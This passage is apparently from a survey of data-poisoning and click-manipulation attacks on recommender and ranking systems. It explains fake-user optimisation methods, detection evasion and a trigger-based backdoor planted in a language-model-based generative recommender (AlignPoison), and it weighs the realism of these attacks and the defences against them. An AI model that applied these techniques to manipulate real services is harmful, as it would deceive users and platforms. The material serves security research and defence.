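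### How matrix factorisation predicts a rating

Much of this work began with matrix factorisation, because companies use it widely. The method gives each user u a short list of numbers, x(u), and each item i a list of the same length, y(i). It predicts the user's rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training looks for the lists that minimise

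Σ [r(u, i) − x(u) · y(i)]² + λ [Σ |x(u)|² + Σ |y(i)|²],

where r(u, i) is a rating and the first sum covers only the ratings that people have given. The second part penalises large numbers, which stops the model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If the lists contain only one number each, it is easy to calculate what a fake user does. Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2, and a user's number reflects how much they like horror films. Two genuine users, each with the number 1, have rated an obscure film −1. With the users' numbers fixed, the best number for the film is

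y = Σ x·r / (λ + Σ x²).

With λ = 1, the film's number is −2/3, so a horror fan whose number is 1.5 gets a prediction of −1.0. An attacker adds a fake user who gives the film the top rating, 2. If the fake's number is 2, the film's number becomes (−2 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.29, and the fan's prediction rises to 0.43. If the fake's number is 0, its rating has no effect. If it is −2, the film's number falls to −0.86, so the fake's top rating lowers the film's predicted ratings for horror fans.

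Training infers the fake user's number from everything that user has rated, so the attacker can't set it directly. Instead, the attacker has to choose the other items the fake user rates, called filler items, to make the fake user resemble the people the attack is meant to reach.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Designing the fakes means solving the nested, two-level problem described earlier. Write F for the fake ratings and θ(F) for the model that training produces from the real and fake ratings together. The attacker looks for the F that maximises

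R(θ(F)),

where R measures the attack's success. Any change to F means fitting the model again.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives a general way to solve this problem for two common kinds of matrix factorisation. The attacker can add a fixed share of fake users, each of whom rates a limited number of items within the normal range. The objective, R, depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to make the whole system useless maximises the total squared change in its predictions for items that people haven't rated. One who wants to promote or demote particular items maximises or minimises their predicted ratings. The attacker can also combine the two goals and give general disruption a negative weight, to promote one film while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible. Li and colleagues call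 this leaving a "light trace".

To improve the fakes, the program needs a gradient, which measures how much R would change if a particular fake rating rose slightly. R depends on the predictions in a simple way, so that part of the gradient is easy to calculate. The fitted model's response to the fake rating is harder to calculate, because training is a long computation with no simple formula for its result.

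Li and colleagues estimate how much a small change in one fake rating would shift the trained model's numbers. The slope of the loss is zero when training finishes, so after the change the numbers must shift just enough to bring it back to zero. In the horror example, raising the fake user's rating by one point raises the film's number by x / (λ + Σ x²), or 2/7. The program moves every fake rating a small step in the direction that helps the attack, refits the model and repeats. Each step treats the genuine users' numbers as fixed, but the refitting updates them.

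In the first version of the attack, each fake rates items picked at random, because searching through every possible combination would take far too long. This makes the fakes easy to spot, since real people rate popular films much more often than obscure ones. The second version adds a term that keeps the fakes looking ordinary. It favours fake ratings with high values of

β·R − Σ [f(v, j) − a(j)]² / 2s(j)²,

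where f(v, j) is fake user v's rating of film j, a(j) is the film's average rating and s(j) is the standard deviation of its ratings. A fake rating two standard deviations from the average therefore costs four times as much as a rating one standard deviation away. A small β produces ordinary-looking fakes that achieve little, and a large β produces effective ones that look odd. The program also adds random noise at every step, which gives a varied sample of good fakes instead of a single best set.

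In tests on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings from 138,000 users, both versions did more damage than random fakes, and the first did slightly more than the second. A statistical test comparing the films that fake and genuine users had rated exposed the first version's fakes (p < 0.05) but not the second's (p of about 0.7). However, Li and colleagues had used the same test to choose β, so a different detector might still have caught the second version's fakes.

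### Aiming for the top ten

Li and colleagues measured changes in predicted ratings, but as Lam and Riedl had argued, a film's predicted rating can rise by a whole point without the film entering anyone's recommendation list. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) therefore designed the attack in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* to raise the hit rate, the share of genuine users who have the target item in their top ten.

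The hit rate has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a fake rating usually leaves every list unchanged. Fang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. For each item in a user's top ten, they subtract the target's predicted rating from the item's and apply a steep logistic function to the difference. The result is about 0.99 if the listed item leads by 0.05 and about 0.01 if it trails by 0.05. The attack tries to reduce the sum of these results, which is roughly the number of listed items that outrank the target.

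They also used an influence function, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if one rating were removed from the training data. It relies on the same reasoning about slopes, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. They used it to find the 400 genuine users whose ratings most affected the predictions for the target, then designed the fakes to get the target into those users' lists. This attack beat one designed around 400 random users in all ten comparisons, and one designed around every user in nine of the ten.

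The program uses the optimised ratings only to choose each fake user's 20 filler items. It then replaces those ratings with random ones centred on each item's real average. Each fake user is therefore much like one of Lam and Riedl's average profiles, but with a far shorter and better-chosen list of items.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon music ratings from 8,844 users and Yelp ratings from 11,534. Here are the hit rates for their method and for Li and colleagues' first version, which picks filler items at random.

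| Fake users per 100 real ones | Music: random fillers | Music: influence method | Yelp: random fillers | Yelp: influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 15.2% | 16.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 18.0% | 25.7% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% | 68.1% |

On Yelp, 0.5 per cent means 58 fake users, and they put the target in the top ten of about 2,600 real people.

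Choosing the filler items carefully matters most when there are few fake users. At 5 per cent fake users, random fillers do almost as well, so most of the effect probably comes from the top rating that every fake gives the target. The data also made the attack easy, because the average music item had fewer than six genuine ratings and the fake users at this level gave the target 442 top ones.

Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fake users from statistics about their ratings. With 0.5 per cent fake users on Yelp, deleting the accounts it flagged cut the hit rate from 22.6 to 4.7 per cent. But they trained the classifier on 800 fakes made by the same attack, and a real service may not have such examples.

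### Deep recommenders and much smaller effects

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) attacks a recommender that both multiplies the numbers representing users and items and feeds them through a neural network. Optimising the fake ratings directly would require retraining this network too many times to be practical, so the paper uses a faster, indirect method.

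The attackers train a copy of the recommender normally, then continue training it with the attack's goal added to its loss, so that it comes to resemble the recommender after a successful attack. For each new fake user, they choose as filler items the ones the copy predicts that user would like. Each time they choose an item, they lower its priority for later fake users, which links the target item to a wider range of items.

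With 5 per cent fake users and randomly chosen targets, the hit rate rose from 0.25 to 1.51 per cent on a small MovieLens data set, from 0.24 to 2.43 per cent on one from the music site Last.fm, and from 0.17 to 0.99 per cent on a larger MovieLens set. These are five- to tenfold increases, but they involve few people. On the small MovieLens set, 47 fakes put the target in the lists of about 12 more real users. On Last.fm, 35 fakes reached about 15 more, and on the larger MovieLens set, 302 fakes reached about 50 more.

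Fang and colleagues' attack probably did so much better more because of the type of data than because of deep learning. Huang and colleagues turned every rating into a 1, which records only that the user rated the item. Five stars from a fake user then count for no more than two stars from anyone else, and an item promoted by 47 fake users has to compete with films that hundreds of people have rated. When a model predicts star ratings, a little-known item with only five-star ratings can rank at the top.

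In one case, on Last.fm, fakes with random filler items again came close to the optimised ones, with a hit rate of 2.16 per cent compared with 2.43 per cent, a difference of about two people. But the optimisation clearly had an effect. In another test, on the small MovieLens set, Huang and colleagues no longer forced the fakes to rate the target and let each method choose all of the fakes' items. The optimised fakes still raised the hit rate from 0.25 to 0.64 per cent, while the other methods had almost no effect.

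### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

An outsider usually doesn't know what kind of model a service uses, so they have to design the fake users on a surrogate model. When the fake users also work on the real model, researchers say the attack transfers.

Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the number of layers in the target's neural network, and their attack on the small MovieLens set lost almost none of its effect. This was an easy test because the rest of the design stayed the same. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tried recommenders that differed much more from the surrogate and found that existing attacks lost much of their effect. The fake users had been fitted too closely to the surrogate's particular parameters.

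Their remedy is to optimise against a range of possible models. The program first trains the surrogate on the real and fake data. It then shifts the surrogate's numbers by a small, limited amount in whichever direction hurts the attack most, improves the fakes against this harder version, and starts again. The two-level problem becomes a three-level one:

min over F, max over δ with |δ| ≤ ε, of A(θ(F) + δ).

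A is the attack's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. The shift is δ, and its maximum size is ε. The third level is training the surrogate to find θ(F). An attack is "sharp" if a small shift ruins it, and this method is designed to find attacks that survive such shifts. It adds little computing time because finding the worst shift takes only one extra gradient calculation per round.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the attack can do against the real model, but the proof assumes that the real model's parameters are close to the surrogate's. This is doubtful because two models can make identical predictions with very different parameters. For example, changing the sign of every parameter in a matrix factorisation model leaves all the products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The parameters are even less likely to be close if the two models are different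 types of recommender. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

Those experiments used 1 per cent fake users and five target items. A hit meant that at least one of the five appeared in a person's top 20. In the main tests, the surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for implicit feedback. The table shows hit rates on MovieLens data from 6,014 users for an earlier attack called RevAdv, with and without the new step. The last three recommenders pass information along a network of links between users and items.

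| Recommender attacked | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

The new step helped against every recommender. On LightGCN, it let 60 fake users get a target shown to about 135 more people than would have seen it anyway, compared with 45 more people for RevAdv alone. Using LightGCN as the surrogate made RevAdv work better against LightGCN but worse against WRMF and BPR, so a more sophisticated surrogate was not better in general.

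The effects were far smaller on a large catalogue. In a data set of 52,643 Amazon customers and 91,599 books, the largest increase in the hit rate was from 0.16 to 0.25 per cent, or about 48 extra people for 526 fake accounts.

Unpopular items were also hard to promote. With BPR on MovieLens, the improved RevAdv raised the hit rate from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent for popular targets and from 0.29 to 0.48 per cent for unpopular ones. Both rates rose by about two thirds, but very few users saw the unpopular items even after the attack. In Lam and Riedl's user-based experiment, obscure films had gained the most, so how easy it is to promote an item with little feedback depends on the recommender.

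### A recommender that writes out the next item

A generative recommender works more like a language model. It reads the codes of the items in a person's history and writes the code of the next item, one piece at a time. YouTube's Gemini-based model works this way. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked smaller generative recommenders, built mainly on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

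Their attacker wants the model to recommend the target only after people interact with a particular popular item, called the trigger. A seller might choose a bestselling tool as the trigger for an accessory. Each fake history contains a few other items, then the trigger, then the target. When the service retrains on these histories, the model learns that the target tends to follow the trigger. The trigger works much like the anchor video in the 2017 YouTube test, but the link is stored in a trained model instead of a table of counts.

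Even a crude version worked well. Zhang and colleagues made fake histories of random items followed by the target, added enough of them to make up 1 per cent of the training data, and tested the model on people whose latest item was the trigger. For industrial products on Amazon, the share of these people with the target in their top ten recommendations rose by only 0.1 percentage points. It rose by 43.3 points when the fake histories had the trigger just before the target.

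The full attack chooses the earlier items by sending short histories to the recommender and recording what it suggests. A history scores highly if the model already tends to recommend the trigger after it, and if its items appear often in the model's suggestions, which indicates that they are popular. The attacker then uses high-scoring histories more often, without relying on a single one. On a data set of short videos, 100 such queries worked almost as well as trying every candidate.

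With fake histories at 0.5 per cent, this method raised the target's share by 36.7 points for industrial products, 21.5 points for office products and 23.2 points for short videos. Fake histories with random earlier items raised it by 19.9, 15.0 and 11.3 points. At 1 per cent, the method's advantage almost disappeared for office products (33.9 points against 33.5) but remained large for videos. In one example, the clean model didn't include a metal clamp among its 50 suggestions for someone who had just looked at a digital caliper, but the poisoned model ranked the clamp first.

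These percentages cover only people who have just interacted with the trigger, so they are not directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' much lower hit rates. If one user in 200 has just done so, a rise of 36.7 percentage points means the target reaches an extra 0.18 per cent of all users. The seller may still prefer those users, since someone who has just looked at a caliper is more likely to want a related tool.

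The attack is also difficult to notice. Recommendations for people who hadn't just seen a trigger stayed about as accurate as before, with a small drop for the videos. An existing fraud detector, set to flag 1 per cent of genuine users by mistake, caught between 0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, about what it would have caught by flagging accounts at random. Zhang and colleagues did not study defences systematically, and a detector that looked for repeated pairs of trigger and target might do better.

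The number of fake histories needed to attack a large service is unclear. Half a per cent of the 250 million examples that YouTube's Gemini-based model trains on each day would be 1.25 million. But fake histories compete mainly with genuine histories that contain the same trigger, so an attack using a less popular trigger might need far fewer. Testing this would require a much larger data set.

### Would a real attacker do this?

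All of these papers test their attacks on stored data, where fake accounts cost nothing and are never closed partway through. Most of the attacks also start from the genuine users' histories. Huang and colleagues defend this by noting that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, but records of clicks and views are not. Xie and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which model the service uses but knows every real user's history. Zhang and colleagues don't assume knowledge of these histories, but their attacker can submit any history to the recommender and read its suggestions, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

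Critics have made similar complaints about other research on attacking machine learning. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers on defending image classifiers against tiny changes to a picture. They called the problems studied "toy games" because real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to describe at least one plausible attacker and what that attacker can do.

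They treat the poisoning of training data as a separate problem, so their criticism does not directly cover fake users. By the same standard, recommender attacks have a realistic motive, since sellers already pay for fake clicks and reviews. The assumptions about what the attacker can do are less realistic. The papers include neither the price of an account nor the risk of losing it, so a limit of 1 per cent of fake users is a poor guide to what an attack would cost.

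In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks, because cost governs both attack and defence. They quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not doing the optimisation. They also reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that 80 per cent ran their experiments on standard benchmarks.

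Their case studies concern evasion, in which an attacker disguises something like a phishing page so that a trained model misses it. They are only indirect evidence about poisoned recommenders. Clumsy attacks are also easier to catch, so the known cases may make attackers look less sophisticated than they are. The argument about cost doesn't depend on those cases, though, and applies equally to fake users.

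Defenders of the research reply that a test should be harder than the attacks a service expects. Li and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They point out that an insider could leak the design. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, make the same case for their own attack, which uses fake users to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. They write that testing a system only with weak attacks gives "a false sense of robustness".

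This is a good reason to do the research, but the published hit rates are not a worst case. The programs find good sets of fake users, not the best possible ones, and later programs often find better sets. With 0.3 per cent fake users on the music data, Fang and colleagues' method achieved five times the hit rate of Li and colleagues' first version. A defence that had coped with the 2016 attack might have failed against the 2020 one. However, a live service that removes fake accounts would see lower hit rates than those measured on stored data. The published rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real service, and are more useful for comparing attacks or recommenders under the same conditions.

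The same experiments suggest roughly when optimisation would be worth paying for. On Last.fm, Huang and colleagues' random fakes needed 35 accounts to reach a hit rate of 2.16 per cent. Judging by the results for smaller attacks, optimised fakes would have needed about 31, and saving four accounts would hardly pay for an hour of an engineer's time. For unpopular films on the small MovieLens set, about 11 optimised fakes could have matched 47 random ones. An attacker who needs thousands of accounts might well pay for a saving of that proportion, especially if each account is expensive. Services that make accounts harder to obtain will deter some attackers but give the rest a stronger reason to optimise their fakes.

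## Fake clicks on search results

A search engine shows results to anyone, with or without an account, and records their clicks. Someone who wants a page to rank higher can therefore search for it and click on it repeatedly, or pay others to do so. Whether this works depends on how much the engine learns from clicks. An antitrust trial produced fairly clear evidence about Google's use of them.

### What Google does with clicks

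Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes user data as "a critical input that directly improves [search] quality" at every stage of a search. The data include which results people click, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page.

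One of Google's ranking systems, Navboost, stores how often people clicked each page after each query. A court exhibit in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* compares it to "just a giant table". Navboost's data covers 13 months of searches, an amount Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. In internal documents, Google counted Navboost among the most powerful parts of its ranking.

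False clicks in a table like this only distort a count. They would affect one page's rank for one query, and if nobody removed them, they would presumably drop out after 13 months. Google's engineers also design by hand the formulas that convert most signals into scores. These formulas often flatten out, so extra clicks probably add little beyond some point.

Data poisoning in the strict sense could happen in Google's newer ranking systems, such as RankBrain and RankBERT. These models generalise from queries with many clicks to queries with few. Google trains them partly on user data, so a false click could in principle change the results for a query the attacker never typed. But the models learn from around a billion examples, so a few hundred false clicks would affect them far less than they would affect the table's entry for a rare query.

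The testimony about these systems dates from 2023. By then Google had built several language models without user data, and AI-written answers did not depend on clicks. Witnesses still expected clicks to help identify the most relevant pages.

The remedies also require Google to give some of its index and user data to qualified competitors. Google (2025) argued in a court brief that letting these companies sell or share the data would violate users' privacy and security. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) dealt with the detailed terms that December. If Google's filters have missed some false clicks, its competitors could train on them too.

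### How well bought clicks are documented

People do buy clicks, but most of the public evidence comes from online shopping. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) cites two press reports as real examples of fake clicks and click farms: a 2018 Wall Street Journal article on how sellers trick Amazon to boost sales, and a 2019 BuzzFeed article on sellers paying $10,000 a month to get to the top. The fake clicks described earlier, which tie a poor product to a popular one, also come from online shopping.

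Web search companies guard against fake clicks. Google told the court that it logs internet addresses partly to detect networks of hijacked computers and fraudulent clicks, and its smaller rival DuckDuckGo has built its own system against click fraud. However, a lot of click fraud targets advertisements, where each click costs the advertiser money, so these precautions don't show that anyone has used fake clicks to change the ranking of an ordinary search result.

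Google ranks pages partly by clicks, and some Amazon sellers pay for tricks to raise their products, but the evidence doesn't show how far bought clicks have moved a page on Google. Even on Amazon, it is hard to tell what bought clicks achieve, because sellers who buy them may also buy reviews or orders. Numerical estimates of the effect therefore have to come from simulations.

### How a ranker learns from its own results

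The simulations use online learning to rank, in which a system updates its estimates after every search. In each round, the system picks K items from a collection of L, shows them as an ordered list and records the clicks. It then has to interpret those clicks, because people may ignore a good item just for being far down the page.

A click model describes how people go through the list. In the position-based model, each position has a fixed chance that somebody looks at it, and each item has an attractiveness, which is the chance that somebody who looks at it will click. The probability of a click on item i at position k is

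P(click) = χ(k) · α(i),

where χ(k) is the chance of being looked at and α(i) is the attractiveness. An item with an attractiveness of 0.3 at a position that 40 per cent of people look at gets a click in 12 per cent of searches. At the top, where everyone looks, an item with an attractiveness of only 0.15 gets more. A ranker that knows the χ values can correct for this. If it has shown the lower item 1,000 times and recorded 120 clicks, it divides by the 400 expected looks and recovers the 0.3.

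The cascade model assumes that people read from the top, click the first item that attracts them and stop. The chance that they look at position k is then the chance that nothing above it attracted them,

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₖ₋₁).

If the top three items have attractiveness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, only 30 per cent of people reach the third item, and 9 per cent of all people click it. An item's clicks therefore depend on the attractiveness of the items above it.

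The ranker also has to decide how often to try items it knows little about. If it always showed the items with the best record so far, a good item that had an unlucky start would never get another chance. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. A common solution is to rank items by an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the item's average click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. CascadeUCB1, a ranker designed for the cascade model, uses

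average + 3 √(ln(t − 1) / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is how many times people have looked at the item.

Suppose that after 10,000 rounds, item A has had 3,600 looks and a click rate of 60 per cent, while item B has had 400 looks and a click rate of 35 per cent. A's score is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 and B's is 0.35 + 0.46 = 0.81, so the ranker puts B first, which gathers more data on B. If people keep clicking B at the same rate, its bonus shrinks, and after about 115 more looks A is back on top. In general, once a weaker item has had about 9 ln t / (gap)² looks, its bonus is too small to make up for the gap in click rates. The logarithm grows slowly, from 11.5 at 100,000 rounds to 16.1 at 10 million, so a good ranker puts weak items first in a smaller and smaller share of searches.

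### Deleting rivals' clicks

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who sits between the users and the ranker, sees each real click and can change it before the ranker records it. The attacker wants the ranker to keep showing a target item that doesn't deserve its place. The attack succeeds if, over T searches, the ranker shows the target in all but o(T) of them and the attacker changes only o(T) clicks. Here o(T) means a number whose share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

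The attacker deletes clicks on the target's rivals and mostly leaves the target's own clicks alone. Once a rival's recorded click rate falls below the target's, the ranker shows that rival only in occasional checks. The attacker has to act only during these checks, which become less frequent over time. Adding clicks to the target would be less efficient, because the ranker would show the target almost every time and the attacker would have to keep adding clicks to maintain its click rate.

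Earlier attacks on bandit algorithms subtracted whatever fraction was needed from a rival's reward, which is impossible here because a user either clicked or didn't. The attacker aims to keep each rival's recorded average a chosen margin, Δ₀, below a cautious estimate of the target's average. If that estimate suddenly drops, deleting one click may not restore the margin. Zuo and colleagues' method then keeps using the older estimate for that rival until it can restore the margin under the new one. They prove that this always leaves a valid record of clicks and non-clicks.

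When the list has K places, the attack needs another adjustment because the ranker must also fill the places beside the target. The attacker picks K − 1 other items at random as companions and deletes clicks only on the remaining items. In the cascade model, deleting a click implies that the user kept reading, so the attacker sometimes has to add a click on a companion or the target further down the list.

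The table gives the guarantees that Zuo and colleagues prove. Δ is the gap in attractiveness between a rival and the target, and the sums run over the items other than the target. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Ranker | Most rounds without the target | Clicks changed, for large T |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, one item per search | (L − 1)(1 + 3 ln T / Δ₀²) | ln T · Σ (Δ + Δ₀) / Δ₀² |
| PBM-UCB, position-based model | (L − K)(1 + ε) ln T / (2κ²Δ₀²) | ln T · Σ (1 + ε)(Δ + Δ₀) / (κ²Δ₀²) |
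| CascadeUCB, cascade model | 12 (L − K) ln T / (pΔ₀²) | ln T · Σ (Δ + Δ₀) / Δ₀² |
| Any ranker that shows weak items only about ln T times | of order ln T | ln T · Σ (Δ + 4β) |

In the second row, κ is the chance that a person looks at the last position, and ε is a small parameter of the ranker. If only one person in five looks that far, the bound is 25 times as high as if everyone did, because the ranker learns slowly about items that few people see. In the third row, p is the product of the K − 1 highest attractiveness values.

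Every bound grows with ln T, but the other factors can be large. If a ranker shows one of 16 items per search and Δ₀ is 0.1, the bound in the first row allows up to about 52,000 of 100,000 searches without the target, so the attacker is guaranteed the target in fewer than half of them. Over 10 million searches, it allows about 73,000, or 0.7 per cent. The cascade bound is looser. With ten places and nine items that each attract half of those who look, p is 1/512, and for two or more outside items the bound guarantees nothing even after 10 million searches. These are worst cases, and an attack may work much sooner. Still, on these bounds, "a vanishing share" describes very long campaigns, which give the engine's owner plenty of time to notice.

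The attack in the last row doesn't require the attacker to know how the ranker works. It deletes each click on an outside item with a probability based on the estimated gap between that item's click rate and that of the weakest member of the protected group. If people click the outside item 60 per cent of the time and the weakest protected item 20 per cent, the attack deletes at least two thirds of the outside item's clicks. The β term reflects the attacker's uncertainty after a single observation, and can make this attack alter considerably more clicks than one designed for a known ranker.

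Zuo and colleagues report simulations only for the position-based model, with 100,000 searches each. One used 16 invented items and a list of eight, and the other used 100 films and a list of ten, with attractiveness values taken from MovieLens ratings. They compared their attack with a crude one that deletes every click outside the protected group. Both attacks got the target into the list about equally often, but theirs changed 50 per cent fewer clicks on the invented items and 40 per cent fewer on the films. Another crude attack, which deleted clicks on everything except the target, failed even though the number of clicks it deleted kept rising in proportion to the number of searches.

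Success here means that an item appears anywhere in the list. In the simulation with invented items, the list holds half the collection, so a random item would appear in it half the time. The film simulation is the harder test because a random item has a one in ten chance of appearing.

### An attack that can stop

Wang and colleagues set a stricter goal of getting the target into first place in nearly every search. One of their methods, "attack-then-quit", works against the rankers BatchRank and TopRank. Both compare items until the evidence favours one group over another, then permanently rank the favoured group higher and stop comparing items between the two groups.

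The attacker deletes every click on other items and records a click on the target each time it appears. After enough rounds, the ranker puts the target in a top group of its own and stops comparing it with other items. The attacker can then stop, and the target stays on top even if real users ignore it.

For a collection of 50 items (L), a list of five and 100,000 searches (T), the proof for TopRank requires the target to appear about 51 times under attack. The target initially appears in one search in ten, so this takes roughly 510 searches on average. The guarantee for BatchRank allows 16 L ln T searches, or about 9,200 in this example, with at most five changed clicks in each.

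Attacks that stopped early did not work against UCB rankers. Wang and colleagues tried deleting all clicks on other items for the first 2,000 searches and, separately, adding clicks to the target for the same period. Neither attack kept the target in first place on CascadeUCB1, a variant of it, or PBM-UCB, probably because these rankers never rule an item out for good, so real clicks gradually correct the ranking after the attack ends. Designers can therefore make attackers keep up the attack by using a ranker that continually rechecks its old decisions.

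The other method changes the results people see without altering their clicks. The attacker first uploads some items that are less attractive than anything already in the collection. Whenever the ranker chooses an item outside the attacker's preferred list, the attacker replaces it on the user's screen with one of these unattractive items. If the user ignores the replacement for a hospital's page, the ranker records that the user ignored the hospital. According to Wang and colleagues, malware in a browser extension could make these replacements. Each click record looks natural because a real person produced it.

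They prove that the attack works against any ranker that shows the best list in all but a vanishing share of searches. The number of clicks the attacker must falsify is at most proportional to the ranker's regret, which is the number of clicks it loses by not showing the best list from the start. An attacker therefore needs fewer falsified clicks against a ranker that learns faster.

In simulations with 50 items and a list of five, both attacks put the target in first place in most searches, and results on MovieLens data were similar. Under the position-based model, replacing items took about 500 searches to mislead TopRank but around 60,000 to mislead BatchRank. Attack-then-quit put the target in first place almost from the start against both algorithms.

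### Why adding clicks is harder

The attackers in these two papers can see and change what real users do on every search. Somebody who hires a click farm has far less power, because the farm can only add its own searches and the real clicks on rival pages stay in the record.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an engine shows one result per search, and fake searchers make up a share f of all searches for a phrase. They always click the target and never click anything else. If the best rival's real click rate exceeds the target's by Δ, the target's recorded rate becomes higher when

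f > Δ / (1 + Δ).

For a rival at 60 per cent and a target at 20 per cent, Δ is 0.4 and f has to exceed 29 per cent. On a phrase with 100,000 searches in total, that means more than 28,600 fake searches, and on a phrase with 10 million it means nearly 2.9 million. The number of fake searches needed grows in proportion to T, so the logarithmic bounds don't apply. On a rare phrase, 29 per cent may be only a few searches a week.

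Malware is limited too. To bring the same rival below 20 per cent by deletion alone, the attacker would have to remove more than two thirds of its clicks, which means infecting the browsers of more than two thirds of the people who click it. The attackers in the papers resemble an insider, or an intruder in the engine's logging system, more than an outsider with a botnet.

None of the simulations filters out suspicious clicks, and neither paper shows that a commercial search engine uses one of these rankers. Zuo and colleagues note that nobody has proved how much click manipulation such attacks require at minimum, so attacks that need less may exist. The papers are useful mainly for showing which features of a learning method help an attacker, such as making permanent decisions.

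### Hospitals that train a ranker together

An attacker may also control a fixed share of the participants in a federated learning system. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which averages the copies and sends the result back. This suits hospitals that want a shared search tool for patient records but aren't allowed to share the records themselves. However, the server never receives the clicks, so it can't check them.

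Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated a federation of ten institutions, of which one to four were malicious. In each of 10,000 rounds, every institution ran five queries, updated its copy of the ranking model and sent it to the server. The attackers wanted to make the results worse for everybody, not to promote a particular page.

The queries and documents came from four public collections, three of them from commercial search engines. People had already graded each document's relevance, and simulated users clicked according to those grades. There were three types of honest user, and the attackers reversed the behaviour of the "perfect" type. The table shows how likely each type is to click a document it looks at.

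| Type of user | Not relevant | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Perfectly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Navigational (wants one good page) | 5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Informational (clicks widely) | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Attacker | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Wang and Zuccon measured the quality of the first ten results by nDCG, a standard score between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to relevant documents near the top. They plotted the losses as curves without giving exact figures. More attackers always did more damage. Two attackers out of ten were enough to lower the score significantly when the honest users were navigational or informational, but it took more attackers when the honest users were perfect.

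The click rates explain most of this. Suppose four participants in ten are attackers. If the rest have perfect users, a perfectly relevant document gets clicked 60 per cent of the time and an irrelevant one 40 per cent. If the rest have informational users, the relevant document gets 54 per cent and the irrelevant one 64, so the model learns the wrong order. This calculation ignores position and pools clicks, whereas the server averages models, but the direction should be the same. Real searchers are closer to the informational type than to the perfect one, at least when they are exploring a subject, so the second, more worrying result is more realistic.

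A malicious participant can also directly alter the model it sends instead of faking clicks. Adding a small amount of calculated noise did less damage than inverted clicks in nearly every case. An attack designed for the server's specific defence did more damage, and it worked against defences that had reduced the effect of inverted clicks. It was most effective when the attackers could see the honest participants' models, but with three or four attackers this access made little difference.

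The defences replace the server's plain average with a rule that gives less influence to unusual models. Krum, which keeps only the one model closest to the others, worked well against inverted clicks once there were two or more attackers, except on the smallest collection. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the closest models, did slightly better with navigational users and worse with informational ones. Two other rules generally helped less. One takes the median of each parameter across the models, and the other drops each parameter's extreme values before averaging. Both failed with informational users when there were many attackers, probably because honest models trained on noisy clicks already differ so much that a malicious one doesn't stand out.

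The defences rarely helped against a single attacker, and when there was no attacker, Krum and the median rule produced worse search results than plain averaging. Krum discards the model updates from nine of the ten institutions in each round, including some useful ones. An administrator usually can't tell whether an attack is under way, but leaving Krum on all the time makes the results worse whenever there is no attack. Wang and Zuccon suggest switching such defences on only when there are signs of an attack, which would require a reliable way to detect one.

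Researchers still use the inverted-click attack to test defences. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) evaluates a new defence, RankGuard, against four attacks, including this one. The attacks range from weak but realistic ones to ones that assume the attacker knows nearly everything.

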